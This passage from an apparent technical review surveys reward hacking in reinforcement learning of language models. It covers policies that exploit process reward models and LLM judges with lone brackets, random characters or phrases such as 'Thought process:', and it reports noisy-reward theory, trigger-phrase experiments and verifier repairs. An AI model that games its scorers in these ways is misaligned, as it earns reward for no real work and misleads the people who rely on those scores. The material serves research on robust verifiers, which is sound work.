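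The same sentence would probably have received little reward from Skywork's PRM, since a single opening line gives no indication of whether the policy will solve a hard contest problem. That PRM rewards text that looks likely to end in a correct answer, and its policy produced such text. Each exploit matches what its PRM was built to predict, but the PRMs also differ in size and in how the researchers combined their step scores, so the runs can't isolate the cause.

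Among the PRMs that Tiwari and colleagues tested, the Qwen PRM reacted more strongly on average to false assumptions and changed numbers, but only the policy trained against it stopped doing mathematics altogether. Detecting errors in finished solutions does not protect a PRM against a policy that stops writing solutions.

The Skywork run is weaker evidence of harm than its curves suggest, because the starting model could barely solve any AIME problems and its accuracy had almost no room to fall. A reward for correct answers might not have raised accuracy much either, since almost every group of solutions would have scored zero throughout. The PPO run with summed step scores, which more than halved accuracy on MATH, is much better evidence that training on a PRM can damage a policy. The Skywork run does show that the average score can exceed 0.8 while nearly every solution is wrong.

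### How much of the gain was style?

Tiwari and colleagues tried to measure how much of the reward gained under Skywork came from wording. They took the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, reworded them without changing the mathematics, and scored them again.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
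| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, a loss of 0.169, or 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this part to style and the remaining 0.226, or 57%, to content.

"Content" here means only what survives rewording. That includes sound reasoning, but also the number of steps, the choice of method, the presence of a definite final answer and any false claim that the PRM fails to detect. Since the policy solved almost none of its training problems, most of the 57% probably comes from features other than sound reasoning. The share of the gain that came from exploiting the scorer may therefore be far above 43%.

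Tiwari and colleagues report no scores for reworded solutions from the starting policy, so some of the drop behind the 43% figure could be an effect of rewording in general. Suppose rewording had lowered the starting policy's average by 0.02, as it did for Skywork's larger PRM in the edit tests. The gain between the two reworded sets would then be 0.472 − 0.226 = 0.246, and style would account for 38% of the original 0.395. If rewording instead cut all scores by the same proportion, style would account for 26%, and the trained policy's scores would depend no more on exact wording than the starting policy's.

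The calculation also assumes that the rewording left every mistake as it was. Smoothing over an error would raise the reworded score and make the style share look too small, and making an error more obvious would do the opposite. Because the figure comes from one policy, one PRM and one small set of problems, it is best read as evidence that wording mattered a good deal.

### How a scorer can pass the edit tests and still be exploited

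Rewording changed Skywork's scores by 0.02 on average in the edit tests and by 0.169 after training. The edit tests used the 7-billion-parameter PRM, while the training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter one, which was also much easier to manipulate in the gradient search. Model size may therefore explain some of the difference, although a single PRM could produce both results.

Suppose a solution involves 25 small wording choices, each of which raises or lowers the PRM's score by 0.007. In ordinary solutions, the choices are made without regard to their effect on the score, so the effects mostly cancel out. If rewording a solution makes each choice again at random, the average change in score is zero and the standard deviation is 0.007 × √50, or about 0.05, which is the value Tiwari and colleagues report for Skywork. By this test, the PRM appears insensitive to wording.

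GRPO reinforces whichever choices raise the score. A policy that has learned all 25 style choices scores 0.175 more than a writer who chooses at random, with no change in its mathematics. Rewording its solutions makes the choices random again and removes the entire gain. These values are invented to resemble the measured ones, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. An edit test measures the effect of varying style in no particular direction, but training pushes every choice toward a higher score.

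GRPO rescales scores within each group, so even a lead of 0.007 affects the policy update when the other solutions score about the same. Groups with such similar scores were probably common on AIME, where the policy almost never produced a correct solution that could have scored well above the rest.

Training can also shift the policy's writing away from the kind of text the edit tests covered, and a PRM's behaviour on familiar text is weak evidence of how it will behave on unfamiliar text. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, find that existing PRMs score the output of reasoning models unreliably. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. To find out why the scores are unreliable, the researchers examined the PRMs' internal activity with sparse autoencoders, networks that break this activity into features, only a few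 of which are active at a time.

### Correcting the score for a feature

Song and colleagues, who published the impossible inequality that scored 0.973, use the same tool to correct a PRM's scores. Their method, Causal Reward Adjustment, addresses causal Goodhart. In their account, annotators gave higher marks to steps with certain patterns, such as familiar phrases or a certain length, and the PRM learned to reward those patterns.

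The method has three stages. Song and colleagues first trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of the PRM, using about 190,000 reasoning steps. They then labelled steps as hacks if they were mathematically wrong but scored highly, and used t-tests to find the features whose activity differed most between hacks and all other steps. Finally, they rescored each step with the suspect feature set to each of its typical values in turn, and averaged the results:

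adjusted score = Σ_z P(z) · r(step, feature set to z),

where P(z) is how often the feature takes the value z across all steps. Suppose a step would score 0.95 with the feature and 0.55 without it, and 30% of steps have the feature. The adjusted score is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.67, whether or not this particular step has it. A policy would then gain nothing by adding the feature.

Song and colleagues tested the adjusted scores in a search that kept the four best partial solutions at each stage, with three policies and two PRMs. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, with gains in all twelve combinations of policy, PRM and dataset. On MATH, accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 points with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, which was trained on noisier labels, and 2.3 points with the Qwen PRM.

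The adjustment lowered the scores of hacked steps by only about 0.04 on average and barely affected the others. Adjusting randomly chosen features did almost nothing. A reduction of 0.04 would still leave the impossible inequality's score above 0.93. Some scores fell much further. In one search, the score of a step that confused a triangle's area with its perimeter fell from 0.813 to 0.618, and the search then found the right answer.

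The results are better evidence that the adjustment works than that style was the cause. The t-test compares wrong steps with high scores against all other steps, including wrong steps with low scores, so any feature that raises the score will tend to be more active in the first group, whether it encodes phrasing or a sign of good mathematics. Song and colleagues don't show that the features they selected are stylistic.

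Their labels are also open to doubt, because two further examples of hacking in the paper's appendix are correct solutions. One concerns the equation 8x³ + 4ax² + 2bx + a = 0, which has three positive roots whose base-2 logarithms sum to 5. The product of the roots is therefore 2⁵ = 32, and it also equals −a/8, so a = −256. The printed solution has the correct sign throughout and gives −256, but Song and colleagues say it contains a fatal sign error. If the labels behind the t-tests include similar mistakes, the method may have penalised some features of sound reasoning.

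Song and colleagues used the adjusted scores only to search among the outputs of fixed policies. The adjustment covers only features that appeared in the hacks they had already found, so a policy trained against the adjusted scores could still learn to produce any other feature that the PRM overrates. The adjustment would also have no obvious effect on the Qwen PRM's score for an opening sentence with nothing after it.

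## How do policies fool a model that compares their answer with a reference?

Policies have learned to earn reward from language-model verifiers that are given the reference answer by writing a single bracket, random characters or the words "Thought process:". These verifiers have an easier task than a PRM, which has to judge reasoning that it may not be able to follow. They only have to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. If the reference is 0.3 and the policy writes "Let's solve this problem step by step", the response should be easy to reject.

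### Correct answers that rules reject

Developers use a language model for this comparison because rules miss correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how many correct answers the rules miss. They used answers that models had written, whereas Xin's audit used rewritten reference answers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets, collected 8,000 answers, and had GPT-4o label each one against the reference. Human annotators checked a sample of such labels and almost always agreed with GPT-4o, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

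Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. On solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, three widely used rule-based verifiers had a precision of about 99% or more. Average recall was 86% for a simple string matcher, and 92% and 93% for the two verifiers that parse mathematical notation. Huang and colleagues give 86% as the average for all three. The rules rejected correct answers such as 45° where the reference was π/4, and n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference was the symbol for choosing 4 items from n.

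Recall fell to 78–88% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four sets, and to 35–58% on WebInstruct-Verified, a set of general science questions. It was also lower for solutions from stronger models, which can solve the problems whose answers are hardest to match by rule. A rule that is adequate at the start of training may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers as the policy improves.

### A model that rechecks the rejections

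To recover these answers, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier. Rules check each answer first, and any answer they accept earns the reward. A language model then checks only the answers the rules rejected. This model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training in verification.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of competition-style problems. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% before training to 55.0% with the rules alone and 57.3% with the hybrid. The hybrid's largest gain over the rules was on AIME 2024, from 15.3% to 20.4%. Training with the hybrid took about a quarter longer. These figures come from the best checkpoint of one run each, so the 2.3-point gap in average accuracy is encouraging but not conclusive.

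The hybrid protects only against false negatives. A wrong answer fails the rules and goes to the language model, whose verdict decides the reward, so the hybrid is just as vulnerable as the language model alone to a policy that exploits false positives.

### Fine-tuning the verifier

Huang and colleagues next tried to improve the language model. They sampled eight solutions to each of 1,000 problems from a stronger model, had the small model write verdicts on them, and kept about 20,000 verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning on these produced R1-Distill-Verifier, which raised precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on answers that the rules had rejected.

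The new verifier did worse as a source of reward. Huang and colleagues checked the training reward by having GPT-4o rescore answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The two rewards stayed close until about iteration 450, when the verifier's reward jumped. GPT-4o's reward later fell steeply and training collapsed. Most of the policy's exploits were single symbols, such as "{", or long strings of random characters.

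The verifier's written reasoning suggests how this worked. One problem asked for 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, with 0.3 as the reference, and the policy answered "{". The verifier completed this answer with the reference, describing it as the set {0.3}, and accepted it, reasoning that a set with one element is equivalent to that element. In another case, the policy wrote random characters where the reference was 2039191. The verifier copied out the characters and declared them equivalent to the reference without comparing the two.

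The same verifier also caused problems on two other training sets. The table also includes general-verifier, a model of the same size that other developers fine-tuned for verification. Both language models ran as part of a hybrid.

| Training data | Before training | Rules alone | With R1-Distill-Verifier | With general-verifier | When R1-Distill-Verifier's reward left GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
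| DeepScaleR | 41.0% | 55.0% | 55.6% | 57.0% | about step 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0% | 58.7% | 55.5% | 60.6% | about step 400 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4% | 41.4% | 35.9% | 45.0% | about step 200 |

The first two rows are averages over the mathematics benchmarks, and the third is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The best checkpoint usually comes before the collapse, so the 55.6% in the first row overstates how well the run went. On the science questions, even the best result was slightly below that of the untrained policy. The general-verifier column shows that fine-tuning a verifier does not always make it exploitable.

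No one could have predicted any of this from the precision and recall figures. In the test set of rejected answers, a verifier that guessed at random had a precision of 0.17, so roughly 17 answers in 100 were correct. Before fine-tuning, the model accepted about 8 of these 17, along with about 4 of the 83 wrong answers. Afterwards it accepted between 10 and 11 of the 17 and still about 4 of the 83, so by this estimate its false-positive rate on ordinary wrong answers stayed at about 5%. But those wrong answers came from a competent model's attempts at the problems, and they probably included few, if any, lone brackets.

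In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether models would accept specific strings as answers. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted "{" on 63% of 471 problems, and the model it was built from accepted it on 13%. They accepted "Thought process:" on 61% and 37%, respectively.

Lyu and colleagues also trained policies against both verifiers, on hard problems and with three random seeds. Policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and its base model in one. However, the researchers had first included such strings in a round of fine-tuning so that the policies would occasionally produce them. Without that step, a policy trained against R1-Distill-Verifier wrote only five such outputs in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the verifier. Huang and colleagues' policy learned to do so without that step, but it wrote 8,192 solutions per iteration, or about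 3.7 million by iteration 450. The rerun supports Huang and colleagues' ranking of the two verifiers.

### Ninety per cent for "Thought process:"

R1-Distill-Verifier is very small, and one might expect a larger model to notice a missing answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions drawn from web material, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge saw the question, the policy's response and the reference answer, and replied YES or NO.

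The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence from the starting point rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 questions it had not seen. It answered 94% of them with "Thought Process:" and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of the responses.

To see how common the weakness was, Zhao and colleagues collected ten responses that contain no answer. Six were openings such as "Solution", three of them in languages other than English, and four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. They submitted these "master keys" to various judges as answers to questions from five benchmarks, three of them mathematical. They told the general-purpose judges to answer NO whenever a solution was unclear or incomplete. The table gives false-positive rates averaged over the ten responses,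 with the highest rate for any single response on any one benchmark in the last column.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 1983–2024 | All five benchmarks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
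| Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 9.4% | 13.8% | 14.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

The verifier that worked well in Huang and colleagues' hybrid accepts fewer than one in ten of these responses overall, but it accepts "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems. A policy needs only one such response to exploit the verifier. GPT-4o's worst case is also a problem, because researchers often use GPT-4o to check other scorers.

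These judges date from 2024 and 2025. The newest judge Lyu and colleagues audited, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 2026, accepted essentially only one of 14 strings.

Rejecting a list of known phrases would not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones close in meaning to three of the master keys, and tested two matches for each key on GPT-4o. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as a correct answer to half of the GSM8K problems.

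This can also happen when the answer is not mathematical. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, describes reinforcement learning with a verifier that compares an agent's actions with reference actions, partly with a language model. On search tasks that required a single action to write out the result, the agent learned to fill that action with strings of increasingly complex code, which the language model accepted. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this.

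### Size, the question and extra reasoning

Zhao and colleagues ran their test on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The smallest had the lowest false-positive rate, but it barely agreed with human verdicts (kappa of 0.10). The false-positive rate rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

They suggest that the largest models solve the problem themselves. A judge that does this may reply YES because its own answer matches the reference, with little regard to the policy's response. If so, hiding the question from the judge should make it harder to fool, and in mathematics it did.

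| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B with the question | Qwen2.5-72B without it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| AIME 1983–2024 | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject questions | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| Open-ended reasoning questions | 62.3% | 50.1% |

The last row doesn't fit the explanation well. A judge that isn't shown the question can't solve it, yet it still accepted an empty response half the time. The pattern for size also doesn't hold for the other model family in the study, where LLaMA3-8B averaged 76.9%, close to LLaMA3-70B. Self-solving may explain many of the errors in mathematics, but the errors on long prose answers must have another cause.

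The wording of the prompt probably also explains a large disagreement between the two studies. Huang and colleagues tested the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 13 kinds of fake answer, and it accepted only 1.2% of them on average. In their tests, false-positive rates mostly fell with size among general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. Their prompt for untrained verifiers left out the question and told the model to reject nonsensical answers, while Zhao and colleagues' prompt included the question. The fake answers differed too, but both sets included bare punctuation, so that difference is unlikely to explain a gap between 1.2% and 66.8%.

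The prompt also complicates Huang and colleagues' main comparison. Their fine-tuned verifiers' prompt included the question but not the instruction about nonsense, so the prompt may account for some of R1-Distill-Verifier's weakness. Lyu and colleagues' rerun doesn't settle this, because they gave each verifier its own usual prompt. Settling it would require testing both models with both prompts.

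Removing the question could in principle lead the model to misjudge answers that are equivalent only in context. For example, 45 and π/4 may be the same answer to a question about an angle, but not to an algebra problem. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out for mathematics and keeping it where equivalence depends on it.

They also tested a remedy that takes more compute, in which the judge reasons step by step before each verdict and the majority of five verdicts decides. The results were mixed. Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on the multi-subject questions but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6%, and LLaMA3-8B's rate on MATH fell from 85.6% to 42.5%.

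Voting can make a bad judge worse. If a judge accepts a given response 90% of the time and its verdicts are independent, the majority of five verdicts will accept it 99% of the time. If the judge accepts it 10% of the time, the majority will accept it about 1% of the time. Voting makes the judge's more common verdict even more common, so it removes occasional errors but reinforces consistent ones. Zhao and colleagues added reasoning and voting together, so their figures can't separate the two effects, but voting alone can't easily explain a jump from 12.8% to 87.6%. The written reasoning must have created most of the new errors.

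### Generative or discriminative?

Huang and colleagues concluded that developers should prefer discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict without writing any reasoning. Across their 13 kinds of fake answer, two versions of the discriminative verifier xVerify had average false-positive rates of 0.1% and 0.4%. Two verifiers that write out their reasoning, R1-Distill-Verifier and general-verifier, had average rates of 18.8% and 7.7%.

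They then put the 3-billion-parameter xVerify into the hybrid and trained on DeepScaleR. At every recorded step up to 550, the training reward was within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Final accuracy on AIME 2024 was 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the first hybrid. This was a single run, and it lasted only about 100 steps past the point where R1-Distill-Verifier had failed. Lyu and colleagues ran a harder test of the 0.5-billion-parameter xVerify by first teaching the policies to write fake answers. None of their six runs ended in exploitation.

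Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. The first is that a policy can use a misleading answer to throw off the reasoning that a generative verifier writes before its verdict. The second is that the two kinds of verifier are trained differently. A discriminative verifier learns only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which may teach it to ignore surface features, while a generative verifier learns to produce a much wider range of text and may pick up misleading associations.

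The first explanation fits the bracket that became {0.3}, and it fits the finding that Qwen2.5-7B did worse on GSM8K when it reasoned step by step. But written reasoning can't be necessary for the failure, because the judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run replied with a single word, as did the LLaMA3 judges that accepted about four fifths of the master keys.

The training explanation has better support. Zhao and colleagues tested Multi-sub RM, which earlier researchers had made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 responses labelled YES or NO. Qwen2.5-7B and Multi-sub RM both reply with one word, but their average false-positive rates are 12.6% and 1.1%, respectively. Zhao and colleagues call Multi-sub RM a generative reward model because it produces its verdict as text, but this report calls it a discriminative verifier because it has learned to give the verdict directly.

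The evidence does not isolate the effect of the training objective. Multi-sub RM was trained on 160,000 examples, while R1-Distill-Verifier was trained on about 20,000, drawn from only 1,000 problems. More varied data might have made a generative verifier just as robust. The comparisons with xVerify also involve different base models and training sets. To find out which factor matters, researchers would have to train one base model twice on the same labelled answers, once with written reasoning and once without, and then train a policy against each version.

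### Teaching a judge to reject openings

To fix their judge, Zhao and colleagues added the kind of response it had been missing to its training data. They sampled 20,000 questions from Multi-sub RM's training data, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. One typical sentence only restated the task of finding the mode, median and average of some students' donations. They labelled all these sentences NO, added them to the original 160,000 examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the combined set. They call the resulting models Master-RMs.

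The table compares three models that all start from Qwen2.5-7B. VerifyBench-Hard is a public test of whether a verifier judges ordinary answers correctly.

| Model | Average false-positive rate | Worst case | Kappa with human verdicts | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| Multi-sub RM (160,000 examples) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
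| Master-RM-7B (180,000 examples) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |

The extra examples did not make the judge too strict, as its agreement with humans hardly changed. The judge also generalized beyond its training sentences. Master-RM-7B rejected almost all of the master keys, including bare punctuation, although none of the keys appeared in its training data and the added examples contained no bare punctuation. The larger version had an average false-positive rate of 0.8%.

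Most of the improvement over the prompted model came from the original 160,000 examples. The added examples helped mainly on the open-ended reasoning questions, where Multi-sub RM still accepted 5.2% of the master keys and Master-RM-7B accepted 0.7%. On the three mathematical benchmarks, Multi-sub RM's acceptance rate was already close to zero.

Zhao and colleagues ran all these tests offline, on fixed responses. They did not measure the most important property, which is how well a Master-RM holds up when a policy is trained against it. The ten master keys come from one policy's exploits of one judge, with some variations. A policy trained against the repaired judge would try millions of other responses, including long ones, and training would reinforce whatever the judge accepted. Before training began, Huang and colleagues' verifier had also improved on every offline measure they used.

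### Answers that are hard to compare

In the studies so far, most mathematical answers were numbers or short expressions, and rules already accept about 90% of correct answers of this kind. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) studied answers that are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The same object can be written in many ways, and the rule-based library math-verify, for example, rejected −4in as a match for −4ni.

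Human annotators judged 168 answers on which two verifiers, math-verify and OpenAI's o3, disagreed. They found math-verify right in 6.0% of cases and o3 right in 94.0%. Because the sample includes only disagreements, the 6.0% figure does not measure how often math-verify is right overall.

They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with three verifiers. The training sets were DeepScaleR and their own Principia Collection, whose problems all have complex answers. The last two columns give the trained model's average accuracy on mathematical and scientific benchmarks with several answer formats. The average before training was 13.3%.

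| Verifier | Agreement with humans on the 168 disputed answers | After training on DeepScaleR | After training on the Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 6.0% | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier | 82.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, an open general-purpose model | 95.2% | 30.5% | 31.8% |

With simple answers, the choice of verifier made a difference of less than two points. With complex answers, training with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier more than doubled the policy's accuracy, while training with general-verifier left the policy worse than before training.

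General-verifier's weakness on the disputed answers was low precision, at 83% against GPT-OSS-120B's 97%. The precision and recall figures imply that it accepted about 14 of the 93 wrong answers, while GPT-OSS-120B accepted 2. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the fine-tuned verifiers' lower agreement with humans mainly to low recall, but that can't explain general-verifier's result, because its recall was 93%, slightly above GPT-OSS-120B's 92%.

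General-verifier has a false-positive rate of about 15%, which gives a policy many errors to exploit, and it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of AIME problems. The policy trained against it fell from 12.5% to 0.4% accuracy on AIME 2024 but rose from 18.1% to 31.1% on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond, so it must still have been answering questions rather than collapsing to a phrase like that. The accuracies alone can't show whether it had found a subtler exploit or had learned from too many wrong verdicts.

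GPT-OSS-120B had also written the Principia problems and supplied their reference answers, by majority vote among eight attempts, so it was comparing the policy's answers with its own. If it shared conventions or mistakes with the references, that could inflate the result regardless of its strength as a verifier. This is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the policy trained with it also improved from 12.5% to 22.7% on AIME 2024, whose answers are plain numbers set by people.

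## Which scoring errors does a policy exploit, and which does it leave alone?

One policy got worse when trained with general-verifier, which accepted about 15% of wrong answers, yet other policies have trained well with checkers that accepted half of all wrong answers. The error rate alone cannot explain this difference. It also matters whether the errors depend on something the policy can control.

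### Errors at random

Take a scorer that returns 1 or 0. It accepts a wrong solution with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ⁻, and nothing else about the solution affects the verdict. On average, a wrong solution then earns ρ⁺ and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. If the true reward r* is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both cases:

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r*.

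GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so the constant ρ⁺ drops out. What remains is the true reward multiplied by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻,

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect scorer has J = 1, and a scorer that flips a coin has J = 0.

Suppose that a scorer accepts 20% of wrong solutions (ρ⁺ = 0.2) and rejects 10% of correct ones (ρ⁻ = 0.1), so J = 0.7. On a hard problem where one solution in ten is correct, it accepts 9 correct solutions and 18 wrong ones out of every 100 solutions. Two thirds of the rewarded solutions are wrong, but training still favours the correct ones, because a correct solution has a 90% chance of a reward and a wrong one has a 20% chance.

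GRPO also divides by σ, the standard deviation of the scores. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a large group the average advantage of correct solutions exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ. In the example, this gap is 1.41 on the medium problem, where half the solutions are correct, compared with 2 for a perfect scorer. On the hard problem, where a tenth are correct, it is 1.58 instead of 3.33. The scorer's errors therefore shrink the gap by 30% on the medium problem and by more than half on the hard one.

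In the simplest version of their model, the share p of wrong solutions changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J fixes the direction. If J is above zero, wrong solutions die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts at random. If it is below zero, wrong solutions take over. Noise that leaves J positive should slow training down without changing where it ends.

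Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests. The policy started at 12.8% accuracy. The results are averages over five runs.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
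| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Accuracy collapsed only when J was negative, as the model predicts. Training stopped after 1,410 updates, so the results can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

Of the two checkers with J = 0.3, the one that never rejects a correct program did slightly worse. Rad and colleagues say that the difference supports their long-run convergence rates, but those rates favour this checker. A likelier reason is the size of the training signal at the start. With groups of eight and 12.8% accuracy, a correct program's advantage exceeds an incorrect one's by about 0.75 on average when the checker's only errors are rejecting correct programs, and by about 0.60 when its only errors are accepting incorrect ones.

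Larger models can also learn from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (2025) that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gives an average J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, close to the 75.85% it reached without noise.

That tolerance does not extend to every model or training set-up. In the same work, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the reward was reversed on 30% of questions, even though J was 0.4. *Noise-Corrected GRPO* (2026), also in Gupta and Joshi's review, found that independent flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Its runs had a fixed length and used a KL penalty. With such a penalty, Rad and colleagues' theoretical model no longer predicts full recovery. A reward with a smaller J pushes less strongly against the penalty,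 so the policy settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

A policy can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic scoring error because the error depends on a feature of the output, such as a word or a format. Random errors occur regardless of what the policy writes. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds by adding errors to an otherwise correct scoring rule. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They then used a correct checker to measure accuracy on 500 new problems.

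| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects outputs with a common equation marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
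| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

J cannot explain the collapse in accuracy in the last row. The checker with the "python" error never rejects a correct answer, so ρ⁻ = 0, J can't fall below zero, and the random-error model predicts no collapse.

The model fails because it gives every wrong output the same chance of acceptance. A policy can produce the word "python" at will, which it can't do with correct answers. At the start of training, ordinary working earned a reward about a fifth of the time, while an output containing "python" earned one every time. The policy learned to write Python-like code and then state a result without running the code. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. Once every output contains the word, they all score 1, so the reward can't correct the policy.

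Rewarding the word "Certainly" did less damage because the policy put the word in front of its normal working. The policy kept the arithmetic it had learned by then, but stopped improving once every output earned the reward. The rule that accepted approximate answers also stalled training, because by about step 50 it accepted nearly every output.

A checker that makes fewer errors can still be a worse source of reward. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of approximate answers their rule accepted, allowing only those above the true value or only those below it. This checker makes strictly fewer errors, but the policies trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. They suggest that one-sided errors push the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

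Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because the policy could learn to avoid them. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than they would have with a correct checker.

### Which triggers take hold?

Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage to see why some triggers ruin a policy and others only slow it down. It is the average advantage, computed from the true reward, of the outputs that contain the trigger. Suppose a group has two correct solutions, with advantages of +1, and two wrong ones, with advantages of −1. If the trigger appears in one correct solution and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33. A negative value means that outputs with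 the trigger are worse than average.

They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They give full figures for four phrases. The product column is frequency times conditional advantage.

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
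| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | +0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | +0.033 | 68% |

Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding as a loss of accuracy that follows conditional advantage times initial frequency. The four phrases don't fit that order, because the one with the second-lowest product has the best result. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors without multiplying them, and the factors seem to play different roles. A phrase that accompanies good work spreads even if it is fairly rare, because ordinary learning also makes it more common, and accuracy then stalls. A phrase that accompanies bad work causes a collapse if it is common at the start and tends to disappear if it is rare.

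The policy rewarded for "reason step by" copied that part of its instructions over and over and never gave an answer. The one rewarded for "let me verify" stopped using the phrase and learned arithmetic normally. The reason is unclear, because at the phrase's initial frequency of 5.9%, about 15 of the 256 outputs in the first update would have contained it, and the checker would have rewarded all of them. Each phrase had only one run, so chance may explain some of the outcomes. The experiment covered only phrases with initial frequencies between 5% and 15%, so it provides little evidence about exploits that start at one in a thousand.

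A trigger also has to earn the false reward reliably for a policy to exploit it. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed permanently. Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither policy exploited the trigger, and training was almost normal.

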